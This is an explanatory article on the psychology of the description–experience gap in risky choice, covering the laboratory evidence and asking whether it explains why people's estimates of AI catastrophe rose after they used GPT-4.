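# Learning about AI risk from use and from text: what the description–experience gap predicts

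## Two ways of learning about a risk, and the question raised in 2023

People learn about risks by reading or hearing about them, and also by experiencing them. Psychologists have compared the two since the early 2000s, mostly with small gambles for money, and have found that people who sample a gamble's outcomes choose differently from people who read its probabilities. They call this difference the description–experience gap. A similar contrast came up in 2023 in the debate over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March of that year, some people who had known the written arguments for years, and others who had ignored them, became more worried once they had used the model. If the laboratory finding carries over to AI, it might explain why, and might even predict that a few hours with a chatbot will change someone's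 estimate of the danger more than years of written argument.

In a May 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how, when a new model comes out and people play with it, many who had not worried about AI risk become much more worried. This had happened to him too, although he had first heard the argument in 2013 and already expected language models to improve fast. He thought this was because something a person encounters directly "seems more real" at a gut level.

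This is one writer's observation and no survey stands behind it. Carlsmith himself named other things that could have produced the same worry in 2023. GPT-4 was better than many people had expected, and around the same time worried experts were signing public letters and quitting their jobs. Either piece of news could alarm a person who had never opened a chatbot. (Most of his essay concerns whether a change of mind that one can see coming is consistent, which is a separate matter.)

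### Description and experience

*Experience and description* (Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga, 2018) defines description as a full or partial summary of a situation in symbols, whether words, numbers or images. It defines experience as an understanding that a person reaches by interacting with the environment.

Parents who look up the side effects of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine will read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Their child's doctor can read the same figures, but also remembers many vaccinated children, nearly all of whom were fine. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues used this case in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) to suggest that such experience is one reason doctors and patients disagree even when their information is equivalent in content.

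A doctor can learn little about a rare harm from their own practice. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, assume that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes a seizure in 2 out of 10,000 children. The chance of seeing no seizure in *n* vaccinations is then 0.9998<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to one half only when *n* reaches 3,466. A doctor would have to give about 23,000 shots to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one case. Most doctors who say they have never seen such a seizure are telling the truth, but their experience is very weak evidence about the rate.

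People who write descriptions choose what to include and how to word it. Descriptions can also cover events nobody has lived through, so they are the only possible source on human extinction. Experience happens at a particular time and place, and people learn from it with little effort and trust it immediately. According to Hertwig and colleagues, people find it hard to learn from events that could have happened but did not. The researchers also treat description and experience as the ends of a continuum, since reading is itself an experience and a vivid story keeps more of the original event than a statistic does.

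Everyone still relies on description, not experience, to learn about AI catastrophe. An evening with GPT-4 may teach a user a good deal about what such systems can do, but it gives them no experience of a catastrophe, a near miss, or even a safe encounter with the kind of system that most of the written arguments are about.

### What a catastrophe estimate is

A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom) in the field, is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Carlsmith, for example, once put the risk by 2070 at 5%, but soon came to think that figure was too low. Estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some surveys ask for a conditional estimate, the probability of catastrophe given that something else happens first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard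 talk, asked about advanced AI "developed unimpeded". A person could give a high answer to that question and a low one to Carlsmith's without contradiction, if they expect that someone will impede development or that nobody will build advanced AI by 2070.

No one can check these numbers against outcomes. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can count the wet ones afterwards, and forty would mean something is wrong with the forecasts. Human extinction can happen only once, and no one would be left to check the forecast. The usual substitute is a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency one can count. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reviews proposed reference classes, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. It argues that extinction from AI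 would resemble past events far less than the collapse of the Soviet Union or the Arab Spring resembled the events before them.

Laboratory findings about risk are of limited use here because no one knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. An experimenter who builds a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss knows that 10% is correct, and so can say that a player who disregards the loss gives it too little weight. If someone's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe rises from 2% to 10% after a week with a chatbot, a researcher can measure the change but can't tell whether the new estimate is more accurate.

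A second mismatch is that the laboratory results are about choices, while a catastrophe estimate is a number that someone states. Hertwig and colleagues explained in 2004 that researchers infer the weight of a rare event from what people choose, and do not assume that it matches any probability those people would give if asked. For example, a doctor may quote the figure of 1 in 14,000 correctly and still act as though the risk were zero.

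### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The research includes a claim about rare events and a claim about precedence, and people discussing AI risk can switch from one to the other without noticing.

The rare-events claim is that people who have sampled outcomes choose as if a rare event mattered less than its probability warrants, while people who have read the probabilities choose as if it mattered more. In the vaccine example, the parent would give the seizure too much weight and the doctor would give it too little. Testing this requires a known true probability, because "too much" and "too little" are measured against it. No one needs to have both kinds of information, and in the standard experiment one group only reads the probabilities while the other only samples outcomes.

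The precedence claim is that experience tends to influence people more than description when they have both. Hertwig and Wulff write that experience often seems to take precedence over description, and that people sometimes ignore the description altogether. A researcher can test the claim by giving the same people a text and some experience that point in different directions, and seeing which one their behaviour follows.

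Even if experience outweighs text, it can leave a person either more or less worried about a risk. Hertwig and Wulff's opening example is South Korea, where the public hardly reacts to North Korean missile tests. North Korea carried out 147 of these tests and six nuclear test explosions between 1984 and March 2020, and none led to an attack. Yet the same public responded to COVID-19 early and forcefully, while most other countries were still doing little. Many observers attribute this to South Korea's experience of a badly handled outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015. On this reading, experience produced calm in one case and alarm in the other. The example illustrates the point but is not a controlled comparison, since South Korea also had unusually good testing and central coordination.

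According to the popular explanation of 2023, contact with the model moved people more than the arguments they already had. This explanation relies on the precedence claim and gets no support from the rare-events claim. Taken alone, the rare-events claim predicts the opposite, because a person who has had several hundred harmless chats is in a similar position to the doctor and should, if anything, act as though disaster were less likely than it is. Both claims can be true of one person at the same time, since the doctor who trusts the memory of past patients over the leaflet also gives seizures too little weight. But the description–experience gap in its usual sense, which is the rare-events claim, does not explain why GPT-4 frightened people.

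### An extrapolation that nobody has tested

Applying any of this to AI risk is an extrapolation. Hertwig and Wulff call even the step from money gambles to vaccines an extrapolation. But the doctors they describe have at least sampled the relevant distribution many times, since each vaccinated child either has a seizure or does not.

Findings from the experiments do not always match how people decide outside them. In *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues (2023) review work on experience in finance, the environment and health, and note that investors seem to like shares that resemble lottery tickets, with a small chance of a large gain. In the experiments, people tend to avoid such options after sampling them. Investors also have statistics and other people's stories, which the standard task leaves out, and Olschewski and colleagues suggest that this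 might account for some of the conflict. Someone forming a view about AI also has this mixture of experience, statistics and stories.

Catastrophes bring a further difficulty, because most people never encounter one. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, give the example of motorcycling, which has a death rate of around 1 rider in 10,000. Most people will never know anyone who died that way, so from experience alone they would put the risk at zero. They can take account of the danger only by relying on description. Laboratory studies rarely test probabilities that low. In these studies, "rare" usually means a probability of 20% or less, most use 5% or more, and the lowest Perfors and Van Dam could find was about 1 in 200.

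Their own first experiment tested lower probabilities, with 519 people who read about options that could wipe out all their points. When one option was free of that risk, people leaned slightly towards it. When both carried the risk, most chose the one with the higher ordinary gain, although it was fifteen times as likely to wipe out their points. The readers apparently noticed whether a catastrophic risk was present but took little account of its size. So people who read about a very small risk may not weight it as the standard gambles suggest.

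Hertwig and Wulff also describe situations to which the gap research does not apply, in which people have no relevant experience and no valid basis for putting numbers on the outcomes. Their example is the first reports of a new disease from Wuhan. Whether AI catastrophe is such a situation is disputed. Anyone who rejects AI extinction probabilities because they lack a reference class has good reason to think it is, and in that case neither of the two claims is much use. Those who think the written arguments support at least a rough number can still ask how people weigh that number against what they see when they use AI.

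As of December 2026, eleven searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web had found no published study that applies the description–experience gap to estimates of AI catastrophe, or tests it on them. The closest work is *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), a review by Davies and Roy-Stang. They observe that nobody can remember an extinction, which may lead people to underestimate the chance of one, and that a long run of good results from AI could hide the risk of a rare disaster until it happens. They also propose an experiment that comes close to testing the gap. Participants would hear that experts see, say, a 2% chance of failure, look at a record with no failures, and then receive warnings or other remedies, so researchers could see how they respond.

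Other studies address only part of the question. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) examines how language models, rather than people, make decisions from experience. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, study how operators judge how often an automated adviser is right, a frequency they can observe. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes that closeness to AI, along with knowledge and media framing, helps shape how people perceive it.

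Several experiments and surveys have looked at text or speech alone. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI risks to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to one of four passages. The Harvard survey measured the effect of a talk and an onstage conversation. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) asked students how their view of the risks of using AI in education had changed after they worked with an AI assistant. None of these studies compares how reading and hands-on use affect a catastrophe estimate.

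## How the gap is measured and what produces it

Psychologists measure the description–experience gap by comparing two groups of people who choose between two options. One group reads about the options. The other sees only two unlabelled buttons on a screen and presses them to find out what each option pays. The gap is the difference between the percentages of each group that pick a given option.

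Many of these experiments offer a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. This choice is a useful example because the rare event is a harm and the numbers are simple enough to show how each suspected cause of the gap would work.

### Three laboratory tasks

In the sampling paradigm, a person has two buttons, one for each option, and can press them as often as they like and in any order. Each press shows one outcome drawn at random from that option. The gamble might show 0, 0, 0, −32, 0, while the other button shows −3 every time. These draws don't affect the person's earnings. When the person feels ready, they choose one option, and the computer makes a single draw from it for real money.

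In the partial-feedback task, a person presses one of two buttons, gains or loses the amount that comes up, and moves on to the next round, often for 100 rounds. They don't see what the other button would have paid, so they can learn more about an option only by taking the risk of playing it. The full-feedback task works the same way, except that the screen also shows what the other button would have paid after each press.

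Hertwig and Erev (2009) report in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* that rare events have less influence than their probabilities warrant in all three tasks. In a 2003 study using the partial-feedback task, Greg Barron and Ido Erev let people choose repeatedly between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, and 63% of choices went to the gamble. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the same options to people in 1979, 20% took the gamble. Repetition might have caused the difference, because Barron and Erev's participants chose many times and Kahneman and Tversky's chose once. The sampling paradigm removes that possibility, because people who sample the options and people who read descriptions of them both make one choice that counts.

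### The 2004 experiment

Hertwig and colleagues used the sampling paradigm in 2004 with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the problems and half sampled the options. Each student received three of six problems, so 25 people answered each problem in each form. Each point was worth 2 cents, so the rare loss in the example would have cost a student 64 cents.

| Option with the better average | Alternative | Readers choosing the better average | Samplers choosing the better average |
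|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In the example, 64% of readers took the certain loss, while 72% of samplers took the gamble. When the rare event was instead a prize of 32 points, samplers took the gamble less often than readers did. Sampling therefore did not make people bolder in general. In both cases, samplers chose as if the rare event mattered less than it did to readers.

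The average difference across the six problems, ignoring direction, was 36 percentage points. Chance alone would produce an average of about 11 points between two groups of 25 with identical preferences. All six differences went in the direction that underweighting by samplers would produce, and five were statistically significant on their own.

### Why readers take the certain loss and samplers the gamble

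The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the gamble this is 0.1 × (−32) + 0.9 × 0 = −3.2 points, against −3 for the certain loss, so the certain loss is better on average by only 0.2 points. The two options would be equal if the chance of losing 32 were 3/32, or about 9.4%, so a person who treats the 10% chance as if it were lower than that should take the gamble.

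The usual explanation of what readers do is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992. In this theory people do not multiply each outcome by its probability. They multiply it by a decision weight, which researchers infer from choices. Hertwig (2011), in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*, gives the 1992 formula for the weight of a loss with probability *p*:

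*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>δ</sup> / (*p*<sup>δ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>δ</sup>)<sup>1/δ</sup>

If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for losses was 0.69, and for gains, where the formula is the same, it was 0.61. Values below 1 raise small probabilities and lower large ones. Putting 0.1 and 0.69 into the formula gives:

- 0.1<sup>0.69</sup> = 0.204 and 0.9<sup>0.69</sup> = 0.930
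- (0.204 + 0.930)<sup>1/0.69</sup> = 1.20
- *w*(0.1) = 0.204 / 1.20 = 0.17

So readers choose as if the 10% chance were about 17%. At that weight the gamble is equivalent to losing 5.4 points, and losing 3 looks much better. (The full theory also shrinks large amounts relative to small ones, but with the published parameters the certain loss still wins.)

Someone who has sampled the options can choose without knowing the probabilities. They can add up the outcomes from each button, divide by the number of presses, and pick the button with the better average. Hertwig calls this the natural-mean heuristic. If the gamble has produced seven zeros in a row, its average is 0, and the person will prefer it to a certain loss of 3.

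The formula describes a typical reader, but groups of readers vary. In *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) gave the same six problems to 110 student readers and 44 samplers from the University of Basel. Only 37% of the readers took the certain loss. Most preferred the gamble, unlike the readers in Haifa and contrary to what the formula predicts. The gap still appeared, because just 11% of the samplers took the certain loss.

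### How large the gap is

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, collected 80 original data sets that used the sampling paradigm. In these, 4,400 people made about 45,000 decisions from experience, and 2,208 people made about 31,000 decisions from description. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, far less than the 36 points found in 2004. Of the 33 data sets that allowed the comparison, 21 showed a gap in the expected direction.

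The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of problem. It was 18.7 points when one option was certain and the other risky, as in the example, but only 7 when both were risky. These figures come from Hertwig and Wulff, who report a similar contrast for the partial-feedback task, 22.7 points against 7.9. Most of the choices in the meta-analysis involved two risky options, which lowered the overall average. Part of the fall from 36 also comes from a different way of counting, because in the meta-analysis differences in the unexpected direction offset those in the expected direction.

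Wulff and colleagues also found that the gap grows as the event becomes rarer, but only when one option is certain. For events with a probability of 5% or less, Hertwig and Wulff give an average gap of 13.3 points across problems with and without a certain option. Paying people according to their choices had no detectable effect on the gap, but practice reduced it, since the gap was smaller in problems that came later in a session.

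### Small samples miss rare events

The students in the 2004 study stopped early, after a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 10% event and seven draws, this is 0.9<sup>7</sup> = 0.478, so about 48% of people who press the gamble's button seven times will never see the loss of 32 and will have no reason to suspect that it exists.

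For an event with a small probability *p*, it takes about 0.69/*p* draws to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. A 10% event takes 7 draws and a 2.5% event takes 28. The doctor's 3,466 vaccinations come from the same calculation. At the motorcyclists' death rate, an observer would need to follow nearly 7,000 riders to have an even chance of seeing a death.

People who do see a rare event may still see it less often than its probability implies. Hertwig and colleagues calculated this for 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option where the event has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw. Of these people, 285 see the event twice, which is the expected number, 323 see it more often, and 392 see it once or never. More people therefore get too low an impression of the risk than too high a one, and the imbalance gets worse as samples get smaller.

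But some people do see the event in a small sample, and they see it in more than 10% of their draws, so the observed frequencies across the whole group average out to the true 10%. Someone who sees the loss once in seven draws has seen it 14% of the time and will estimate the gamble's average at −4.6. Small samples therefore leave most people too relaxed and a minority too worried.

The 2004 data fit this arithmetic. The rare event appeared less often than expected for 78% of samplers and, according to Hertwig's later review, never appeared in 44% of samples. In Hau and colleagues' study, samplers drew a median of 11 times per problem and never saw the rare event in 50.3% of trials. In the meta-analysis, people missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

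People stop so soon, even though each press is free and takes a few seconds, partly because small samples make choices look easy. The two options in the example differ by 0.2 points on average, which would take a great many draws to detect. Someone who has seen only zeros from the gamble perceives a difference of 3 points, fifteen times as large, and sees no need to go on. Hertwig calls this the amplification effect.

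### Recency and remembered cases

Even a person who has drawn many times may give some draws more weight than others. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws from each option into an earlier and a later half. The later half predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half 59%. A rare event has usually not happened recently, so giving more weight to recent draws would reduce its influence.

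Hertwig describes a simple model of how this could work. After each draw, the person updates their estimate of an option's value:

*A*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1 − ω<sub>*t*</sub>) × *A*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + ω<sub>*t*</sub> × *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, with ω<sub>*t*</sub> = (1/*t*)<sup>φ</sup>

*A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the estimate after draw *t*, *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the outcome just seen, and φ sets how much weight the new outcome gets relative to the previous estimate. When φ is 1, every draw counts equally and the estimate is an ordinary average. When φ is below 1, later draws count for more.

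Suppose someone draws from the gamble seven times and the loss of 32 comes up on the second draw. If φ is 1, the final estimate is −4.6, and the person should take the certain loss of 3. If φ is 0.5, the five zeros that follow the loss raise the estimate to about −1.0, and the gamble looks better. If the loss comes on the seventh draw instead, a φ of 0.5 gives an estimate of −12. Recency reduces the influence of rare events on average but greatly increases the influence of one that has just happened.

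The evidence for recency is mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found it, nine did not, and two found that early draws counted for more. Recency appeared mainly when people could decide when to stop sampling, which suggests that some apparent recency results from how people stop. A person who samples until one option seems clearly better will tend to stop just after a run of draws in its favour, so the last draws will favour the chosen option even if the person weighs all draws equally.

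People might also decide by recalling a few past cases. In a competition at the Technion, research teams tried to predict choices in new problems. Hertwig and Erev report that the leading models for experienced choices were all built on a similar assumption, that a person recalls about five experiences with each option and tends to pick the option that did better in them. Five recalled cases will leave out a 10% event 59% of the time, even if the person has seen it ten times in a hundred outcomes. The success of these models does not prove that people think this way, and Hertwig and Erev considered some of them psychologically implausible.

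Still, some process of this kind seems necessary to explain the full-feedback task. After 100 rounds that each show both outcomes, hardly anyone can have missed a 10% event, yet rare events have less influence on choices than they should. Hertwig and Erev suggest that people look for past situations that resemble the present one, as a firefighter does when judging how a fire will spread. They admit that it is hard to predict which situations people will treat as similar.

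### Whether sampling error explains nearly everything

The gap in the sampling paradigm may have a much simpler explanation. If half the samplers never saw the loss of 32, they might weigh information the same way readers do and differ only in what information they have. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued for this view in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*. They obtained the raw data of the 2004 experiment, replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had actually seen, and applied prospect theory with its published parameters. Most of the samplers' choices contradicted the theory under the true probabilities, but most were consistent with it under the observed frequencies, at about the same rate as the readers' choices.

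Fox and Hadar also repeated the task with 46 students at Ben Gurion University and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely followed the observed frequencies, with a median correlation of 0.97, so the students had not misjudged what they saw. Prospect theory matched 63% of choices when Fox and Hadar used these estimates, compared with 40% when they used the true probabilities. It still left many choices unexplained, since guessing between two options would get 50% right.

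The loss problem of 2004 gives their view some direct support. Twelve of the 25 samplers saw the loss of 32 less often than expected, and all twelve took the gamble. Of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as expected, six (46%) took the gamble, compared with 36% of readers. With so few people, that ten-point difference means very little. Nearly all of the gap in this problem came from people who saw the loss less often than expected.

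Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008), in *Biased samples not mode of presentation*, tested the idea by giving each reader a description of the sample a partner had drawn, a method called yoking. If the partner drew the loss once in ten presses, the reader's description gave the loss a 10% chance. The gap was 27 points when readers saw the true probabilities and about 7 when they saw their partner's sample. Rakow and colleagues concluded that how people receive information has no effect when the information is identical.

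Defenders of a psychological gap replied that yoking can make the choice trivial. If a sampler has seen only zeros from the gamble, the yoked reader gets a description in which one option loses nothing and the other loses 3. Both the sampler and the reader will choose the first. Hertwig describes a later yoked experiment in which people chose after 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 draws. The two groups chose alike after 5 draws, but by 50 draws, when the samples were fairly accurate and the choice was no longer obvious, their choices had diverged.

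Other experiments reduced the sampling error directly. Hau and colleagues raised the payments tenfold, which led people to draw a median of 33 times, and the gap fell from 27 points to 13. When they told another group to draw 100 times, the gap was 17 points, even though only about one person in 200 would fail to see a 10% loss in 50 draws from the gamble. More sampling removed roughly half of the gap, but increasing the draws from 33 to 100 did not reduce it further.

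In 2009, Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart eliminated sampling error by having people make 80 draws in which the frequencies of the outcomes matched the true probabilities exactly. For example, someone who drew 40 times from an option with a 10% chance of a loss would see that loss four times. By Hertwig's count, a gap of 15 points remained, compared with 31 when people sampled freely. Four of the six problems showed a difference in the expected direction.

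When researchers fix the number of draws, people no longer decide when they have seen enough, which may change how they attend to the outcomes. Wulff and colleagues avoided this problem by searching their collection for trials in which the observed frequency happened to be within a tenth of the true probability, for example between 9% and 11% for a 10% event. The gap was still present in the 3,681 trials they found, and it appeared in five of the six problems that had enough of these trials to analyze separately. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also found underweighting in people who had sampled every outcome.

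Even after matching, the groups differ in how certain they can be about the probability. A reader who sees "10%" knows it, while a sampler who has seen one loss in ten draws can only estimate it. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, measured this difference by calculating how likely it is, given a sample, that one option has the better true average. Their method can be applied to the example by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any draws. After one loss in ten draws, there is then a 28% chance that the true probability is below 9.4%, in which case the gamble is the better option. For a reader who knows that the probability is 10%, that chance is zero. So even a sampler with a perfectly accurate sample has some reason, which the reader lacks, to take the gamble.

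Klingebiel and Zhu separated the effect of uncertainty about the true probability from the effect of the experience itself by adding a group that read a record of someone else's sample. This group gave small probabilities less weight than people who read the exact probabilities did, and people who drew the samples themselves gave them the least weight. This suggests that both effects contribute to the gap that remains after matching.

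Small samples probably account for most of the gap when people sample freely, but they can't account for all of it, because a gap has also appeared with matched samples and with full feedback. The size of the remainder is unclear because it varies widely with the method. Wulff and colleagues list estimates between 3.5 and 26.1 points from studies that reduced or removed sampling error, while Klingebiel and Zhu cite experiments with very large or exhaustive samples that found no significant gap.

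### The reversed gap

Some researchers who correct for sampling error find a gap in the opposite direction. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016), in *The reversed description-experience gap*, reanalysed two sets of earlier data and ran three new experiments. They fitted prospect theory to the frequencies people had seen and found that samplers overweighted small probabilities more than readers did. David Kellen and colleagues found the same result in 2016 with about 100 people, who each faced 114 problems in both forms.

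Glöckner and colleagues explain this mainly by regression to the mean. People who estimate a frequency from experience make errors, and when the true figure is near zero, there is more room to err upwards than downwards. Their estimates of rare events will therefore be too high on average, and their choices will reflect this. The researchers also point out that when a problem has one certain option, a reader knows it is certain, but a sampler who has seen −3 on seven presses can't rule out a different outcome on the eighth. That may help to explain why the usual gap is so much larger in these problems.

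Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?*, explain that the ordinary gap and the reversed one can both be true of the same person, because the two findings compare the person's weighting with different benchmarks, the frequency in their own sample and the true probability. Suppose someone draws 30 times from the gamble and sees the loss once, a frequency of 3.3%. If they weight what they saw according to the prospect-theory formula, they treat it as 8.6%. They overweight the loss relative to their sample, more than doubling its frequency, but still underweight it relative to the true probability of 10%. Because 8.6% is also below the 9.4% at which the options are equal, they will take the gamble.

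Other measurements of how samplers weight the frequencies they have seen differ from this result. Hertwig reports that Hau and colleagues found nearly accurate weighting, with the parameter at 0.93 for losses and 0.99 for gains, while Ungemach, Chater and Stewart found underweighting. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023), in *Explaining the description‑experience gap in risky decision‑making*, suspect that the method is at fault. Such analyses usually assume that people remember every draw perfectly and learn equally from good and bad surprises. Haines and colleagues simulated people who learn unevenly, and showed that a researcher using the standard analysis would mistake this for a peculiar weighting of probabilities. When they reanalysed real choices from 104 people, models with learning or forgetting explained the behaviour better than models that only changed the weights.

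The disagreement affects what we can infer about people who have experienced a rare event. The ordinary gap arises largely because many people have seen too little of the event, so we can infer much less from it about those who have seen it. If Glöckner and colleagues are right, those people may give the event more weight than people who have only read about it would.

### When experience raises the weight of a rare harm

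When people have to choose an option to learn about it, a bad early experience can leave them too pessimistic about it for a long time. Suppose the first press on the gamble in the partial-feedback task brings the loss of 32. The player's average for that button is now −32, and it would take ten harmless presses in a row to bring it above −3. But the player doesn't want to press it again, and the task shows them only the results of buttons they press, so their bad impression stays. A player who starts with a run of zeros may be too optimistic, but they will keep pressing, and will sooner or later meet the loss and correct their view.

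Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. It depends on people no longer learning about an option once they avoid it. The effect should therefore be weak or absent in the sampling paradigm, where people can keep trying both buttons for free, and in the full-feedback task, where the screen keeps showing what the avoided button would have paid. It can also turn people away from gambles with a rare large prize, if the usual outcome is poor and they give up before the prize appears. Because this looks the same as underweighting the prize, Barron and Ursino controlled for the hot-stove effect, and they still found underweighting.

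Memory may also favour extreme outcomes. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue that people with limited time to think should give more attention to the consequences that matter most, even when others are more probable. In their model, a person imagines a few outcomes before choosing, and more extreme outcomes are more likely to be among them. The model reproduces the common tendency to overestimate how often extreme events occur.

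This works against the effect of relying on a few remembered cases. Mason (2024) notes that the small samples people use are less likely to include rare outcomes than common ones. Both influences apply to a harm that is rare and extreme. If each memory of losing 32 were three times as likely to come to mind as each memory of losing nothing, five recalled cases would leave out the loss 24% of the time instead of 59%. The factor of three is only an illustration, but it shows that a fairly modest advantage in memory could offset much of the effect of rarity. This advantage can only help people who have some memory of the harm.

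Economic depressions provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Using surveys of American households since 1960, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel reported in 2011 that people who had lived through years of poor stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Recent years counted for more than distant ones, but early experience still had a visible effect decades later. Like the samplers who happened to draw the loss of 32, people who lived through the Great Depression had experienced a rare event, and they remained more cautious than younger people who knew of it only from books. Those who then stayed out of the stock market also earned nothing from its recovery, like the player who stops pressing the button.

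People who have lived through a rare harm can be less careful than people who have only read about it. Hau and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Eldad Yechiam, Barron and Erev, which compared Israelis living in an area with repeated terrorist attacks to tourists who had only read or heard about such attacks. The residents were more willing to take risks. Residents and tourists differ in many ways, and a tourist can easily avoid the danger by going somewhere else. But the residents' experience also included many days without an attack.

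## When people have both a text and their own experience

In almost all the experiments described so far, each person either read about a gamble or sampled it. Those experiments show how readers differ from samplers, but not which source people follow when they have both, as they often do with real risks. Someone who reads that a drug can cause heart attacks may already have taken it for two years without trouble.

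### Four states of knowledge

Hertwig and Wulff sort people who face a risk by whether they have a description of it, experience of it, both or neither. Their main example is the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella.

| | No experience | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A first-time parent who reads about the vaccine will probably give its rare harms too much weight. | A doctor who knows the statistics and has vaccinated many children will often follow experience, depending on the circumstances. |
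| No description | Researchers who meet an unknown disease have neither source. Hertwig and Wulff call the gap research "mute" on this state. | A doctor who ignores the statistics will usually give rare harms too little weight, but may give them too much after a bad case. |

These are expectations, which Hertwig and Wulff derive largely from gambles for money.

Readers' choices depend on what the text includes. A parent who reads only that between 2 and 16 of every 10,000 vaccinated children have a seizure caused by fever may lean against the vaccine. A fuller text would add that when people are exposed to rubella during a certain stage of pregnancy, it harms the unborn child of 320 to 1,800 of every 10,000 who are unvaccinated and 3 to 54 of every 10,000 who are vaccinated. The parent may then give too much weight to the rare harms of vaccinating and of not vaccinating, and the vaccine will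 no longer look especially dangerous.

A text can also raise people's estimates without giving any probabilities. Hertwig and Wulff cite support theory, which says that people judge a danger more probable when someone lists the specific harms it includes. A warning that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, heart disease and asthma attacks should therefore lead people to give a higher probability of harm than a warning that it harms health. Because this effect is on the probability people state, it is directly relevant to their estimates of catastrophe.

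For people who rely on experience, the effect of a bad event can wear off. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of young drivers, who made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns after a severe collision. The change lasted at least two months. In the third month, risky driving increased but stayed below its earlier level. One interpretation is that each safe trip after the collision slightly reduced its effect on the driver.

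The precedence claim is about the remaining cell, in which people have both a description and their own experience. Experiments on this cell have varied when people receive the description, whether it agrees with what they see, and whether they see outcomes at all.

### Warnings before and after safe experience

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether a warning works as well on people who have already taken a risk safely as on people who have not yet taken it. Students at local universities chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents, but each press carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15 instead. The warning named the risky button and stated this chance exactly. Some participants, chosen at random, read it before their first press. The others read it after their fiftieth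 and also learned then that the risk had been there from the start.

The order should make no difference to someone who reasons by the rules of probability. After 50 rounds, everyone has had the same warning and seen no losses. The safe record is also very weak evidence against the warning, because if the warning is accurate, the chance of 50 presses without a loss is still 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 95%.

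In practice the order made a large difference. In the second experiment, 67 people got full feedback, so the hot-stove effect could not explain any difference. Over the last 50 rounds, those who had read the warning at the start chose the risky button 53% of the time, compared with 80% for those who had read it halfway through. Barron and colleagues had to leave out the few people who saw the $15 loss. They avoided this in a third experiment, with 46 people, by revealing any losses only at the end, and the figures were 46% and 71%.

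Habit explains part of the difference. People tended to repeat their recent choices, and those who read the warning late had mostly been pressing the risky button until then. The researchers estimate that habit accounted for most of the difference just after the late warning, but that its effect had largely faded 25 rounds later. Averaged over the second half, 70 to 90% of the difference came from a more lasting effect, a lower general willingness to take the risk among people who had known about it from the beginning.

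Two further experiments complicate the result. In the fourth, 60 people spent the first 50 rounds only watching what the two buttons would have paid, with no money at stake. The timing of the warning had no significant effect on their later choices, and even those who read it first took the risk 77% of the time. In the fifth, 50 people read full descriptions of both buttons and decided in advance how to divide 100 plays between them. They gave the risky button only 28% in one version of the task and 24% in the other.

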